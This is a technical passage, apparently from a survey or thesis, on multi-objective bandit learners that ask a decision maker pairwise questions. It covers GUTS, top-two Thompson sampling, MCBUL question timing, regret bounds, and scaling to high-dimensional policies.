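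The table reports questions only as percentages, but the algorithm's rules limit their number. A waiting period of 20 limits GUTS to one question every 21 pulls, or 23 in 500 pulls. If the percentages also refer to the first 500 pulls, GUTS without a waiting period used at most about 50 questions. The two Amsterdam traffic experts took around ten seconds per pairwise question, so at their speed 50 questions would take less than ten minutes.

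### When wrong answers accumulate

In the noise experiment described earlier, GUTS waited five pulls between questions. When the noise was highest, at 20% of the best arm's utility, a series of wrong answers could lead it to a worse arm.

The disagreement rule helps explain why such an episode can last. Once wrong answers have made the learner 95% sure of the wrong arm, two utility draws disagree in only about 10% of rounds, so it rarely asks the question that would correct it. In the remaining rounds, it mostly pulls the wrong arm. Those pulls can't reveal the error, however many there are, because a reward vector contains no information about what she likes. A learner with a single objective is better protected, since pulling a bad arm lowers its estimate of that arm.

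GUTS will eventually ask the user again in this situation, as long as the posterior leaves some probability for other arms. In the noisiest runs, the number of questions rose together with regret. One remedy would be to repeat an important question occasionally, even when both utility draws agree, but then every user would have to answer more questions, including those who rarely make mistakes.

### What a simulated user leaves out

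Every user in these experiments was a program with a fixed utility function. It answered immediately, did not get tired, and made errors that were independent and equally large from the first question to the last. Judging by Kingsley's students, real people are probably least reliable at the start, and GUTS relies heavily on the first answers when deciding which arms to pull.

The waiting period models only part of a decision maker's unavailability, because it leaves out slow replies. In the simulations, the decision maker may be unable to take a question for twenty pulls, but once she takes one, she answers before the next pull. If a real decision maker takes a day to reply, the algorithm has to continue without her answer, and the vectors she is comparing may no longer be relevant when she replies.

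The polynomial utilities are also smooth, as the Gaussian process assumes. The experiments do not include a user whose utility drops suddenly, such as a director who rejects any plan with an average response time above eight minutes.

Time may be a problem even for a patient and accurate person. If the ambulance service tries one plan per day, 500 pulls take well over a year. The director's priorities could change during that time because of a new budget or a series of complaints, but GUTS gives all answers equal weight, however old they are. Reymond and colleagues see an advantage in keeping people involved, since the learner can update its estimate when preferences change and people may trust a system more if they can see how it uses their answers. Testing whether people do trust it more would require a real decision maker who experiences the results of the pulls, which Roijers and colleagues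 left for future work.

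## Choosing when to ask under a limited number of questions

The ambulance director might agree to answer only ten questions. GUTS cannot plan for such a limit. It asks a question whenever two utility draws disagree and its other conditions hold, so it could use up all ten early. Reymond and colleagues study a learner that is given two fixed limits in advance, one on pulls and one on questions. Once it has used up both, it names one arm, and the run succeeds if that arm is the decision maker's best.

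Researchers call this task best-arm identification. It suits a service that tests its plans in a simulator, where a bad plan wastes computing time but doesn't delay an ambulance, so user regret doesn't matter. Because questions and pulls have separate budgets, asking a question never uses up a pull. The learner therefore has no reason to leave questions unasked and only has to decide when to ask them.

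### Top-two Thompson sampling

*Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (Russo, 2016) points out that ordinary Thompson sampling is poorly suited to this task. Thompson sampling aims to earn reward, so in the long run it almost always pulls the arm that already looks best. Confirming that this arm is best also requires good estimates of its closest rivals. Suppose the posterior gives plan A a 95% chance of being best, plan B 4% and plan C 1%. Thompson sampling pulls the plans in these proportions, so B, the closest rival, gets one pull in 25.

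Top-two Thompson sampling draws a value for every arm and flips a coin. On heads, it pulls the arm with the highest value. On tails, it redraws until a different arm has the highest value and pulls that one. In the example, A now gets 50% of the pulls, B 40% and C 10%.

Russo proved that the posterior probability of the wrong arms then shrinks exponentially with the number of pulls. With a fair coin, the exponent is at least half the best possible exponent, so in the long run this version needs at most about twice as many pulls as the best rule.

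The multi-objective form draws a mean vector for every arm, draws a set of weights from the particle belief described earlier, and ranks the arms by the resulting utility. Because different weights favour different arms, uncertainty about the weights spreads the pulls over more arms.

The leading arms also supply the question. The learner draws one set of weights and one plausible result per arm, including the noise of a single pull, and shows the decision maker the two results that rank highest. Suppose it draws weights of (0.6, 0.4) and these results:

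| Drawn result | Utility under the drawn weights |
|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.40) | 0.58 |
| (0.50, 0.65) | 0.56 |
| (0.30, 0.80) | 0.50 |

She compares the first two. With a linear utility, she prefers (0.70, 0.40) if her weight on the first objective is above 0.56, so her answer splits the possible weights near the drawn value of 0.6. Reymond and colleagues found these questions more pertinent than those of ITS. But unlike GUTS, the rule does not remove dominated arms first, so it can waste a question on a pair such as (0.70, 0.40) and (0.65, 0.38).

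### Asking first, last or throughout

Reymond and colleagues compared three fixed schedules on 10,000 bandits, generated randomly so that 40% of the arms were undominated. For reference, they included a learner that pulled every arm equally often and asked its questions at the end, and another that knew the utility function from the start.

| Schedule | Named the best arm | Bandits on which it was the best of the three schedules |
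|---|---|---|
| Equal pulls, questions last | 66.96% | – |
| Top-two, all questions last | 67.80% | 0.11% |
| Top-two, all questions first | 72.70% | 13.53% |
| Top-two, questions evenly spread | 75.07% | 86.38% |
| Top-two, utility known | 83.29% | – |

Asking the questions at the end was barely better than pulling every arm equally often. Spacing them evenly closed half of the gap between pulling arms equally and knowing the utility function, and asking them at the start closed about a third.

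Asking first beat asking last even though the learner knew nothing about the arms and had to ask about made-up results. The decision maker's answers to such questions are still evidence about her weights, just as her answers about an arm's estimated results remain evidence after later pulls change the estimate. The made-up questions are also varied. If each one divides the range of weights at a random point, eight error-free answers leave a fifth of the range on average. Perfect halving would leave only 1/256, but a fifth can be small enough to rule out many arms before the first pull.

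A learner that waits until the end to ask can ask realistic questions, but it has already used its pulls. It has to measure every undominated arm, because any of them could be the decision maker's favourite. Suppose it has 200 pulls and four undominated arms, the best two differ in utility by 0.1, and the noise in each pull has a standard deviation of 0.5 in utility. With 50 pulls per arm, the estimates put the best two in the wrong order 16% of the time. If early answers ruled out the other two arms, the best two could get 100 pulls each, and the error rate would fall to 8%. Even perfect answers at the end cannot correct these errors, because they do not improve the estimates of the arms.

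Spreading the questions over time has both advantages, because early answers narrow the search and later questions are about trade-offs that the arms actually offer.

Early questions probably worked well largely because the utility was linear. With two objectives, a linear utility has one unknown number, and an answer about any pair of vectors can help estimate it. In a Gaussian-process model, an answer mainly informs the learner about similar vectors, so questions about unrealistic results would be less useful. Asking first may therefore not be better than asking last for a decision maker like the one in the five-arm problem.

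Asking last might also do better with a learner designed for it. *Bayesian Anytime Pareto Set Identification for Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) applies the top-two idea to whole Pareto fronts, dividing the pulls between the front that currently looks best and a challenger. Finding the whole front can also be faster than finding one arm. In *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove that when two arms each lead by the same margin on half of M objectives, identifying the front is M/2 times faster than identifying the best arm under a strict order of priorities, though there is no advantage with two objectives. If the front is already known, asking last is the obvious choice, and Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo (2025) use pairwise questions to search it for the decision maker's preferred solution.

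### Planning the questions by simulation

Even spacing ignores what the learner has found out so far. Monte-Carlo Bayesian Utility Learning (MCBUL), which Reymond and colleagues propose as an improvement, decides before every step whether to ask a question or pull an arm, and which arm to pull. It does this by simulating many possible futures and recording them in a search tree. Each simulation works as follows:

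1. Draw a mean and a noise level for every arm, and a set of weights, from the current belief. Together they form an imagined bandit with an imagined decision maker.
2. Starting from the current belief, choose actions in the tree by an upper-confidence-bound rule like the one described earlier. Asking a question is one of the actions. The imagined bandit supplies the rewards and the imagined decision maker the answers, and the simulated learner updates its belief after each.
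3. On reaching a belief that is not yet in the tree, add it.
4. Use the multi-objective top-two method until both budgets run out.
5. Score the final belief, and add the score to the average of every action taken inside the tree.

After the last simulation, MCBUL picks the first action with the highest average and carries it out on the real bandit. It then updates its belief and starts again.

The method can assign a value to a question because the simulated learner has no access to the imagined weights. If asking now tends to lead to better final recommendations, the average for asking rises.

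Rewards are continuous, so two simulated pulls of an arm practically never give the same result. Every pull would lead to a new belief, and the search tree would never grow beyond the first action. MCBUL therefore treats rewards in the same cell of a grid as equal. The grid is centred on the arm's estimated mean, and its cells shrink as the estimate improves. With two objectives and ten intervals on each, the grid has 100 cells. The computation needed for the search rises steeply with the number of arms and objectives.

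### Two ways to score a simulation

The first scoring rule gives 1 if the simulated learner recommends the best arm of the imagined bandit, and 0 otherwise. An action's average score is then an estimate of the chance of recommending the best arm after taking that action.

The second rule measures how confident the simulated learner is at the end. It draws arm means and weights from the final belief 1,000 times and counts how often each arm is best. If plan A is best in 620 draws, plan B in 300 and plan C in 80, the score is 0.62.

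Over many simulations that end in this same belief, plan A is the best arm of the imagined bandit about 62% of the time, so the first rule would also average 0.62 if the learner recommends A. But each of its scores is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Asking one question slightly earlier might change the final chance of success by only half a percentage point. To estimate an action's value with a standard error half that size, the first rule would need about 38,000 simulations of that action. The second rule removes much of this noise but needs 1,000 extra draws per simulation.

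### What MCBUL gained

Reymond and colleagues tested MCBUL on 30 bandits with two objectives, running each experiment 1,000 times per bandit. With the second scoring rule and 100,000 simulations, MCBUL identified the best arm 78.38% of the time, compared with 74.48% for spacing the questions evenly and 85.26% for a learner that knew the utility function. MCBUL closed 36% of the gap between even spacing and the learner that knew the utility function, and it beat even spacing on all 30 bandits.

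The first rule needed about ten times as many simulations for similar accuracy. With a million simulations, it had a higher average than even spacing but beat it on only 22 of the 30 bandits. For about the same computing time, the second rule was always better.

A gain of 3.9 points over 30,000 runs is far too large to be chance, but it is less clear that better-timed questions caused it. MCBUL also chooses which arm to pull by looking ahead, while the fixed schedules use the top-two rule, so some of the gain may come from better pulls. One could test this by giving the tree search the same evenly spaced questions and letting it choose only the arms. The learner with known utility also uses the top-two rule and might do better with look-ahead, so its performance is not a strict upper limit.

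All the utilities were linear and a program answered the questions, so the decision maker's utility function was always among those the learner was considering. The best setting also requires 100,000 simulations with 1,000 draws each, or 100 million draws, before a single action. That is reasonable if the service tests one plan per day, but not for a website that has to respond at once.

### When questions have a price

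Under a fixed limit, the learner can ask up to that number of questions without penalty, but no more. Other researchers instead penalize the learner for each question, so it must also decide how many to ask.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) uses tree search to decide when to ask, but its learner also tries to earn utility as it learns. Asking a question takes up a round that the learner could have used to pull an arm, and may also carry a fee. The learner can choose among several teachers who share one utility function but differ in reliability. In a simulated task of recommending conferences to a student, it earned more utility than learners that mixed random pulls and questions for the first 50, 100 or 200 rounds and then stopped asking. The 100-round and 200-round learners found the best conference about as often as it did, so its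 advantage over them came mostly from losing less utility during the search.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because the tree search could also choose whom to ask. The fixed learners always asked the middle one of three professors, who is so unreliable that he would pick the better of two papers worth 8 and 1 only 52% of the time. The tree search could ask a nearly infallible professor. When Freedman and colleagues had a randomly chosen professor answer instead, the tree search typically failed to find the best conference, so choosing whom to ask probably mattered more than choosing when to ask.

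*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) uses a single budget of 500 units for both measurements and questions. Measuring a design uses 5 units, and a pairwise question uses 1. Asking how much one objective would have to change to make two results equally good uses 1.15 units. This figure comes from a study of 83 roofing professionals, who needed about 15% more time and effort for such questions. The algorithm takes whichever action has the highest expected benefit per unit used.

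On the hardest of four test problems, QUIVER's regret was 2.82, compared with 3.77 for a method that asked no questions and 3.90 for methods restricted to one type of question. These are averages of five runs with standard deviations between 0.9 and 1.5, so the differences could be due to chance. The restricted methods also asked 347 to 400 questions, which left them about 20 measurements given how much of the budget each question used, while QUIVER made about 92. They may have done worse because they asked too many questions, rather than because they were restricted to one type.

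QUIVER averaged 36 questions on every problem and changed only the mix of question types, so these results do not show that it adapts how many questions it asks. A baseline that asks at fixed intervals would be the most direct test of timing, but Burnat leaves it out of the results table. The benefit-per-cost rule measures the benefit of a question as reduced uncertainty about the weights, but the benefit of a measurement as increased utility. Utility has no natural unit, yet rescaling it would change how often the algorithm asks questions.

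The best number of questions also depends on how much weight the goal gives to people who fare badly. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses data on people's tastes in ten kinds of sushi. A simulated learner asks about some kinds and guesses the rest, with a penalty of 0.3 per question. Four questions were best when the goal gave no extra weight to people who fared badly, and the best number rose to all ten as that weight grew. This is probably because guesses suit typical people, so those with unusual tastes fare worst when the learner asks few questions. Average success rates like the ones above can also hide poor results for these people.

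### Stopping when the choice is good enough

In best-arm identification, choosing an arm that is 1% worse than the best counts as a complete failure. Telling two nearly equal arms apart can take many questions, even though the decision maker would lose little by choosing either.

*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) lets the learner stop asking questions once the choice is good enough. The user answers each question by stating how many times better one alternative is than another. After each answer, the method calculates the probability that each rival beats the current leader by more than a tolerance, such as 5%, and adds these probabilities up. The total is never less than the probability that at least one rival beats the leader by that much. The method stops when the total is below 10%. For example, it stops if three rivals have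 probabilities of 5%, 3% and 1%, which add up to 9%.

In simulations that allowed two additional comparisons per alternative, the rule saved 11–36% of those comparisons. The loss exceeded the tolerance in at most 9.5% of the runs that the rule stopped, just within the limit. The rule depends on a prior for how noisy the answers are, so the risk of exceeding the tolerance could be higher for a user who is much less consistent than the prior implies.

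In this problem, the user judges the alternatives directly, so there are no pulls. A bandit learner could use a similar rule by drawing arm means and utility functions from its posteriors and counting how often some arm beats the leader by more than the tolerance. If that happened too often, the learner would still have to decide whether another pull or another question would reduce the risk more.

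## What has been proved about regret and the number of questions

GUTS has no proven regret bound. Roijers and colleagues explain that its Gaussian processes make one hard to prove, and they accept this in exchange for a utility model that can take any shape. That is a reasonable trade, but nobody knows how badly GUTS can perform on a problem unlike the ones they tested.

A regret bound would also limit the number of questions. Whenever GUTS asks a question, its two utility draws disagree, so at least one of them favours an arm other than the decision maker's best. Each draw is equally likely to do so, and GUTS pulls the first draw's choice, so the chance of a question in any round is at most twice the chance of a wrong pull. Each wrong pull costs at least Δmin, the utility gap between her best arm and the runner-up, so

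E[questions] ≤ 2 · E[wrong pulls] ≤ 2 · E[regret] / Δmin

In the five-arm problem, Δmin is 0.4375, so an expected regret of 20 would mean at most 91 questions on average. The same argument works for ITS.

### Why the usual proof does not carry over

The usual proof for Thompson sampling with normal rewards relies on two properties of the normal distribution. The draw for a well-measured bad arm is rarely far too high, and the draw for the best arm is high often enough that the learner keeps trying it. Both properties hold when the utility is linear, because a weighted sum of normal variables is normal, but they may not hold when the utility is non-linear.

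In the five-arm problem with the product utility, if the learner's belief about each objective of the arm (0.1, 0.9) is normal, centred on the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.1, then the first objective has a 16% chance of being negative, which makes the utility zero. The belief about utility therefore has a 16% spike at zero and a lopsided spread above it. The same uncertainty about the objectives also affects some arms more than others. The resulting standard deviation of utility is 0.50 for this arm and 0.36 for the balanced arm, (0.4, 0.4).

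Roijers and colleagues saw this effect in their benchmark, which is given the utility function. With six objectives, its regret varied widely between runs. In several runs, the utility function was steeper at a worse arm than at the best one, which amplified small errors in the draws.

A learner that knows the utility function might try to avoid the problem by converting each reward vector into a utility and running ordinary Thompson sampling on the utilities. Durand and Gagné (2017), in *Estimating Quality in Multi-Objective Bandits Optimization*, tested this on a user who wants at least 0.5 on the first objective and, given that, as much as possible on the second. Each pull either succeeded or failed on each objective, so its utility was 1 only if it succeeded on both, and the learner ranked arms by µ₁·µ₂. That ranking puts (0.78, 0.60) above the user's true favourite, (0.54, 0.72), so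 she gets 0.12 less utility on every pull, however long the learner runs.

### The preference radius

Durand and Gagné base their analysis on the arms' value vectors, for which the learner's beliefs remain normally distributed. They give each arm a preference radius ρₐ. If each arm's estimated value on every objective is within that arm's radius of its true value, the arm with the highest estimated utility is the user's best arm.

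In the five-arm problem, suppose all arms share one radius ρ. The worst case underestimates the balanced arm by ρ on both objectives and overestimates (0.1, 0.9) by ρ on both. The balanced arm stays ahead if

(0.4 − ρ)² > (0.1 + ρ)(0.9 + ρ)

The ρ² terms cancel, which leaves 0.07 > 1.8ρ, or ρ < 0.039. With a noise variance of 0.005, an arm needs about 13 pulls before its standard error is half that radius. If the balanced arm keeps a radius of 0.039, the dominated arm (0, 0.8) can have a radius of 0.139, which requires only one or two pulls by the same standard.

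For Thompson sampling with normal beliefs about the vectors, Durand and Gagné prove a bound that has this form, apart from terms that do not grow with T:

R(T) ≤ Σₐ Δₐ · ln(dTΔₐ²) · (C/ρ_b² + c/ρₐ²)

The sum runs over all arms except the best arm b, Δₐ is the utility lost by pulling arm a, d is the number of objectives, and C and c do not depend on T. Regret therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of pulls, and halving every radius quadruples the bound.

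For a linear utility, an error of ρ on every objective changes the utility by ρ, so the radius can be half the gap Δₐ. The bound then has the order Σₐ ln(dTΔₐ²)/Δₐ, much like the single-objective result. For the product utility, half the gap is 0.22 but the radius is only 0.039, because the utility changes by about 5 per unit of error near the balanced arm and 6.25 near its rivals. Using half the gap in this case would make the bound about 32 times too small.

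Durand and Gagné also apply the shortcut to users with hard limits, which appears to be a mistake. Under their condition, the best arm's radius cannot exceed its margin over the limit. In their test problem that margin is 0.04, while half the smallest gap is 0.06. The general bound still holds for such users, but with the smaller radius.

The bound also requires noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1/(4d), which is 0.125 with two objectives and 0.042 with six. The random bandits used to test GUTS had an average variance of 0.05, so they meet the condition with two objectives but not with six. The condition may be necessary only for the proof, since regret still appeared to grow at the predicted rate with Durand and Gagné's success-or-failure rewards, which had variances of up to 0.25.

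The constants are too large for the bound to predict actual regret. With two objectives, Durand and Gagné set C to e²⁴, about 26 billion. Even for a single rival arm with a gap of 1, their bound for linear utility exceeds the regret from always pulling the wrong arm for about the first six trillion pulls.

Durand and Gagné's result nearly applies to the GUTS benchmark, but their algorithm uses a fixed noise level, whereas the benchmark also estimates how noisy each arm is. The result does not apply to GUTS itself, because it does not involve learning the utility function. Their learner either knows the function or shows the user one drawn vector per arm in every round, and the user picks the best without error. With twenty arms and 1,500 pulls, the user would have to make 1,500 faultless choices among twenty vectors.

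### Logged data and a limited number of questions

A news site may have millions of records of which articles it showed and how readers reacted. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *IMO3*, reweight such records to estimate the value vector of a new policy without new pulls. If the old policy showed an article to 10% of readers and the new one would show it to 30%, each recorded result for that article counts three times. Capping these weights at M keeps a few rare records from dominating the estimate.

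The learner shows the system's designer the estimated value vector v of a policy, and she says whether it is acceptable. If her utility is the linear function w·v, she says "yes" with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w·v)). This resembles a comparison with an unstated baseline, such as the current policy. The learner first finds the best policy for each of L random sets of weights. It then chooses how often to ask about each policy to minimize the largest remaining uncertainty about any policy's utility. After Q answers, it fits the weights by maximum likelihood and recommends a policy.

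The regret here is the utility lost by the final recommendation. With high probability, it is at most

L · exp(−Δ²c²Q / 2g) + 2‖w‖ · M · √(d · ln(2d/δ) / 2N)

Here Δ is the smallest utility gap between the best of the L policies and any other, c is a lower limit on the slope of the answer curve, N is the number of records, and δ is the small probability of failure allowed. The term g measures the remaining uncertainty and equals d for the best choice of questions. The proof assumes that the policy with the highest estimated utility is among the L candidates.

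Only the first term depends on the number of questions, and it shrinks exponentially as that number grows. The second term shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so halving it takes four times as much data. In experiments with 20,000 records, the algorithm performed worse than a version that knew the true value vectors, and asking more questions did not close the gap.

Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that a number of questions proportional to ln L is enough for low regret, but the constant can be large. With L = 500 (as in their experiments), two objectives, a gap of 0.1 and c = 0.2, the first term falls to 0.05 only after about 92,000 answers. In the experiments, however, with only 100 questions and enough records, the algorithm approached the performance of the version that knew the true vectors.

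The researchers also tried adapting the questions to earlier answers, but this brought no gain. The result is compatible with Reymond and colleagues' finding that the timing of questions matters, because the IMO3 learner has all its data before the first question, so answers cannot affect what it measures.

### When the learner sees only comparisons

In *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues (2026) prove a bound for a learner that receives no rewards. In each round, the learner picks two points x and x′ from a possibly continuous space and observes which one the person prefers. The probability that the person prefers x is the logistic function of f(x) − f(x′), where f is their utility function. f can be any function that is smooth enough for a kernel given to the learner in advance.

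Their algorithm resembles the question step of GUTS. It makes two independent draws from a Gaussian process, finds the best point under each, and asks her to compare them. Regret is the dueling-bandit measure described earlier, which counts both points. The bound is

R(T) = Õ(β · √(T · Γ(T))), with β of order √(Γ(T) + ln(1/δ))

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms, and Γ(T) is the most information about f that T answers can provide. Regret therefore grows roughly as Γ(T)·√T. For the squared exponential kernel, which GUTS uses, Γ(T) grows only as a power of log T, so a hundred times as many rounds gives a little more than ten times the regret. The researchers' experiments used a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions. The power of T in its bound is 0.67 in one dimension, 0.79 in two, and 1 in five, where the bound no longer guarantees anything.

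Comparisons produce a lopsided posterior, so the learner in the proof draws from a normal approximation whose mean is a regularized logistic fit to the answers. With high probability, the true utility differences lie within β standard deviations of that fit, and the learner widens its draws by a factor of β. GUTS doesn't widen its draws, so the theorem would not cover it even if the arms' value vectors were known.

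One constant in the bound is the inverse of the smallest slope of the logistic curve over all possible pairs. It equals 57 when utilities differ by at most four units of her noise, and about 22,000 when they differ by up to ten. The bound can therefore get worse as her answers become more reliable, even though more reliable answers should help. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) prove a bound for general classes of utility functions without this unfavourable dependence. They conclude that comparisons are as statistically efficient as direct observations of reward.

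Lazzaro and colleagues also match the growth rate known for Thompson sampling with numerical rewards, but regret can differ even when it grows at the same rate. In their simulated search among 63 catalyst compositions, a learner that observed hydrogen yields directly had much less regret than one that relied on comparisons after the same number of rounds. Comparisons were better only when they were sufficiently cheaper than measurements.

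For linear utilities over options with d known features, *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) gives a regret bound of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. In all these dueling problems, the learner asks a question in every round, so the bounds do not show how few questions would be enough.

### When the user also reports a number

In the framework of Cao and colleagues, each pull also reveals the user's utility as a number. In their 2026 paper, the user also names her most important objectives in order before each pull, as in a request for a "cheap and clean" hotel. Her utility is linear, with weights wᵢ that need not add up to one, and she names objective i first with probability exp(wᵢ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ).

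Adding the same amount to every weight leaves these probabilities unchanged, but it can change which hotel is best. For example, a user with weights (1, 0) and another with weights (2, 1) name their priorities with the same probabilities:

| Hotel | Utility with weights (1, 0) | Utility with weights (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| (0.6, 0.9) | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The two users prefer different hotels, but a learner given only their priorities cannot tell the users apart. Cao and colleagues prove that such a learner has regret proportional to T for some users. The result concerns questions about objectives and does not apply to comparisons of outcomes. Asking each user to choose between these two hotels would reveal the difference.

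The numerical utilities remove the ambiguity. With K arms, weights of at most B and an average of m objectives named per round, each user's regret is of order

(√(d³/m) + B · d^{3/2} · √K) · √(T ln T)

Their earlier algorithm, which used only the numerical utilities, had regret of order √T · ln T. The new bound is smaller by a factor of √(ln T), which is about 3 at 20,000 rounds if the constants are equal. Naming more objectives reduces only the term with m, which is likely to be the smaller one when there are many arms. The user does not have to name her priorities in every round, but the number of times she does so must grow in proportion to T.

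Cao and colleagues also allow for a share ε of rankings that mix up the objectives, for instance because a language model misread her request. A modified algorithm has additional regret of order √(εT) · ln T. At 20,000 rounds with ε = 0.2, this expression is about 630, compared with 445 for √(T ln T), so the errors could more than double the bound. As ε approaches one half, no method can reliably infer her weights from the rankings.

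### Which assumptions match ITS and GUTS

| | Noisy reward vectors | Unknown utility | Non-linear utility | Answers | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITS | yes | yes | no | noisy pairs | yes |
| GUTS | yes | yes | yes | noisy pairs | yes |
| Durand and Gagné | yes | no, or a faultless choice among all arms | yes | none, or the best of all arms | yes |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | yes, logged in advance | yes | no | noisy "acceptable" or not | no |
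| Lazzaro and colleagues | no | yes | yes | noisy pairs | yes |
| Cao and colleagues | yes | yes | no | ranked objectives and numerical utilities | no |

None of these bounds covers noisy reward vectors, an unknown non-linear utility and pairwise answers together. Durand and Gagné's result comes closest to handling uncertainty about the arms, and Lazzaro and colleagues' result comes closest to handling uncertainty about the person's preferences. Combining them is difficult because each proof holds fixed what is unknown in the other. In GUTS, an arm's estimated utility can be wrong because of errors in its estimated value vector, the estimated utility function, or both. A steep utility function amplifies errors in the vector.

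*Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and Ramachandran, 2026) analyses a learner with two posteriors, one over the reward function and one over how the environment responds to actions. Its guarantee is about the quality of the final policy, and the person compares whole sequences of behaviour rather than vectors of measured objectives.

A cruder algorithm than GUTS would be easier to analyse. Suppose the learner knew the preference radius and how reliably the decision maker can tell the estimated vectors apart. It could pull every arm until all estimates were probably well within the radius, then repeat each comparison and take her majority answer. If her errors were independent, the pulls per arm and the repeats per comparison would need to grow only as log T, and so would regret and the total number of questions. But the learner would not normally know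 the radius or her reliability in advance, and it would measure every arm equally carefully, including those she would reject at once. Roijers and colleagues designed GUTS to avoid that waste, but a proof is missing for this kind of selective learner.

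## Where the approach breaks down with continuous, high-dimensional policies

The regret bound of Cao and colleagues grows with the square root of the number of arms, and the bound of Durand and Gagné adds a term for every arm. This matters little when an ambulance service chooses among twenty finished plans. But suppose each plan sets ten numbers, such as how many vehicles wait at each of ten stations. With ten possible settings per number, there are 10 billion plans, and a simulator that tests one per second would take 317 years to test them all. If the numbers can vary continuously, no list could contain all the plans.

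### Arms, parameters and objectives

The difficulty of such a problem depends on the number of arms K, the number of policy parameters D (the numbers that define a plan) and the number of objectives d. These can vary separately. Twenty neural networks with a million parameters each still make a twenty-arm bandit. GUTS could choose among them as easily as among twenty hand-written plans because it uses only the results of each arm. The parameters matter once the learner has to search through their possible values. With ten settings per parameter, K is then 10^D, while d may stay at three as D grows.

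### The steps that need a list of arms

GUTS keeps a separate posterior for every arm, so pulling one plan gives it no information about a plan that differs by a single vehicle. After 1,500 pulls, it would have no data on more than 99.9999% of the 10 billion arms. If all the untried arms have the same normal prior, some of their Thompson samples will land more than six standard deviations above the mean, so GUTS would choose an untried arm in almost every round and hardly ever return to a plan that had done well.

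GUTS next removes the arms that another arm dominates. Checking every pair would take 5 × 10¹⁹ comparisons. With two objectives, sorting the arms first avoids most of these, but the learner still has to draw a value vector for every arm in every round. Finding the best arm under each of its two utility draws then takes about five and a half hours per round at a million arms per second. In a continuous space, an optimization routine has to search for the maximum instead, and it may stop at a plan that is better than nearby plans but not the best overall.

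The rule for asking questions also fails. In a continuous space, the two utility draws almost never have exactly the same maximum, so they count as disagreeing even when they favour effectively the same plan. The disagreement condition therefore almost never blocks a question. The significance test would block nearly all of them, because with two objectives Hotelling's test needs a total of at least four pulls across the two arms, and the learner would rarely pull the same plan twice.

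Top-two Thompson sampling uses about half its pulls on rivals of the arm that looks best. In a continuous space, the closest rival is a policy almost identical to the best one, so the learner could use its whole budget choosing between policies when the choice makes no difference to the decision maker.

With a single model of how results depend on the parameters, as in Bayesian optimization, the learner does not need separate posteriors but still has to search for the maximum.

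### Why the number of questions need not grow

The decision maker's utility function depends only on the value vector, so continuous, high-dimensional policies don't make her preferences more complicated. If the director cares about three objectives, she compares sets of three numbers, whether a plan has ten parameters or a million.

In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this for sequential problems with linear utility. They assume a known Markov decision process, which is a model of the possible situations (states), the available actions and the probability of each next state. The user names the better of two policies whenever their utilities differ by more than ε, and otherwise says she cannot tell them apart. Their algorithm needs on the order of d·log(d/ε) comparisons,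 which does not depend on the number of states or actions.

In a simplified example, the decision maker's weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and two policies have value vectors (10, 2) and (4, 8). Their utilities are 6.8 and 5.6, so she prefers the first. The learner then weakens the first policy by mixing it with doing nothing, which is worth zero on every objective. She prefers the second policy to a 50% chance of the first (worth 3.4) and to a 75% chance (5.1), but she prefers an 87.5% chance (5.95) to the second policy. An 81.25% chance is worth 5.525, and with ε = 0.1 she cannot tell it from the second policy. The learner infers that 0.8125 · (10w₁ + 2w₂) is about equal to 4w₁ + 8w₂, which gives weights of 0.61 and 0.39. The same five questions would work for any two policies with these value vectors, however complicated.

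Most of the computation goes into finding suitable policies. With d objectives, the algorithm solves up to d² single-objective problems to find a varied enough set, then one more to find the best policy for the estimated weights. For three objectives, that is at most ten problems. A Thompson-sampling learner would need to solve far more, because each new utility draw can have a different best policy. GUTS makes two draws per round, or 3,000 in 1,500 rounds. If each draw required an hour of training, the run would take 125 days. Each optimization also becomes slower as the problem grows. The standard method Shao and colleagues mention takes time proportional to the square of the number of states.

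They can calculate every value vector because they know the model. A learner that has to estimate the vectors by trial might need 125 pulls per policy and objective, as in the earlier calculation for the 20-arm problems. It could not reuse those pulls for the next policy without a model that links the two policies.

Preference learning depends least on the search for good policies when the utility function is linear, because comparisons between poor policies are then still informative. If the utility function is nonlinear, the learner has to find good policies before it can learn much about the decision maker's preferences among them.

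Finding good questions can be hard even with linear utility. *MORAL* (Peschl et al., 2022) describes a learner that asks for comparisons between pairs of trajectories (complete runs of a policy). Searching all possible pairs for the most informative one was computationally intractable, so the learner chose pairs from runs of its current policy, which risked leaving it stuck on a locally optimal policy. When it chose these pairs at random, it matched the simulated user's preferences less well after 50 questions than after 25. The researchers suspect that the current policy's runs varied too little.

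### What more objectives do

Adding objectives makes preferences harder to learn. GUTS still had sub-linear regret on the random 20-arm bandits with four and six objectives, but the gap between it and a learner that knew the utility function widened. Roijers and colleagues attribute this to the curse of dimensionality, since GUTS has to estimate a function of more variables while the informed learner only has to maximize one number.

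The table shows how several quantities grow with the number of objectives. The second column gives the average number of undominated arms when the objectives are unrelated, as they were in these bandits. The third gives how many coefficients of a third-order polynomial affect preferences.

| Objectives | Undominated arms out of 20 | Polynomial coefficients | Particles at equal spacing | Cells in MCBUL's reward grid |
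|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 9 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 19 | 5,050 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 34 | 171,700 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 16.5 | 83 | 92 million | 1 million |

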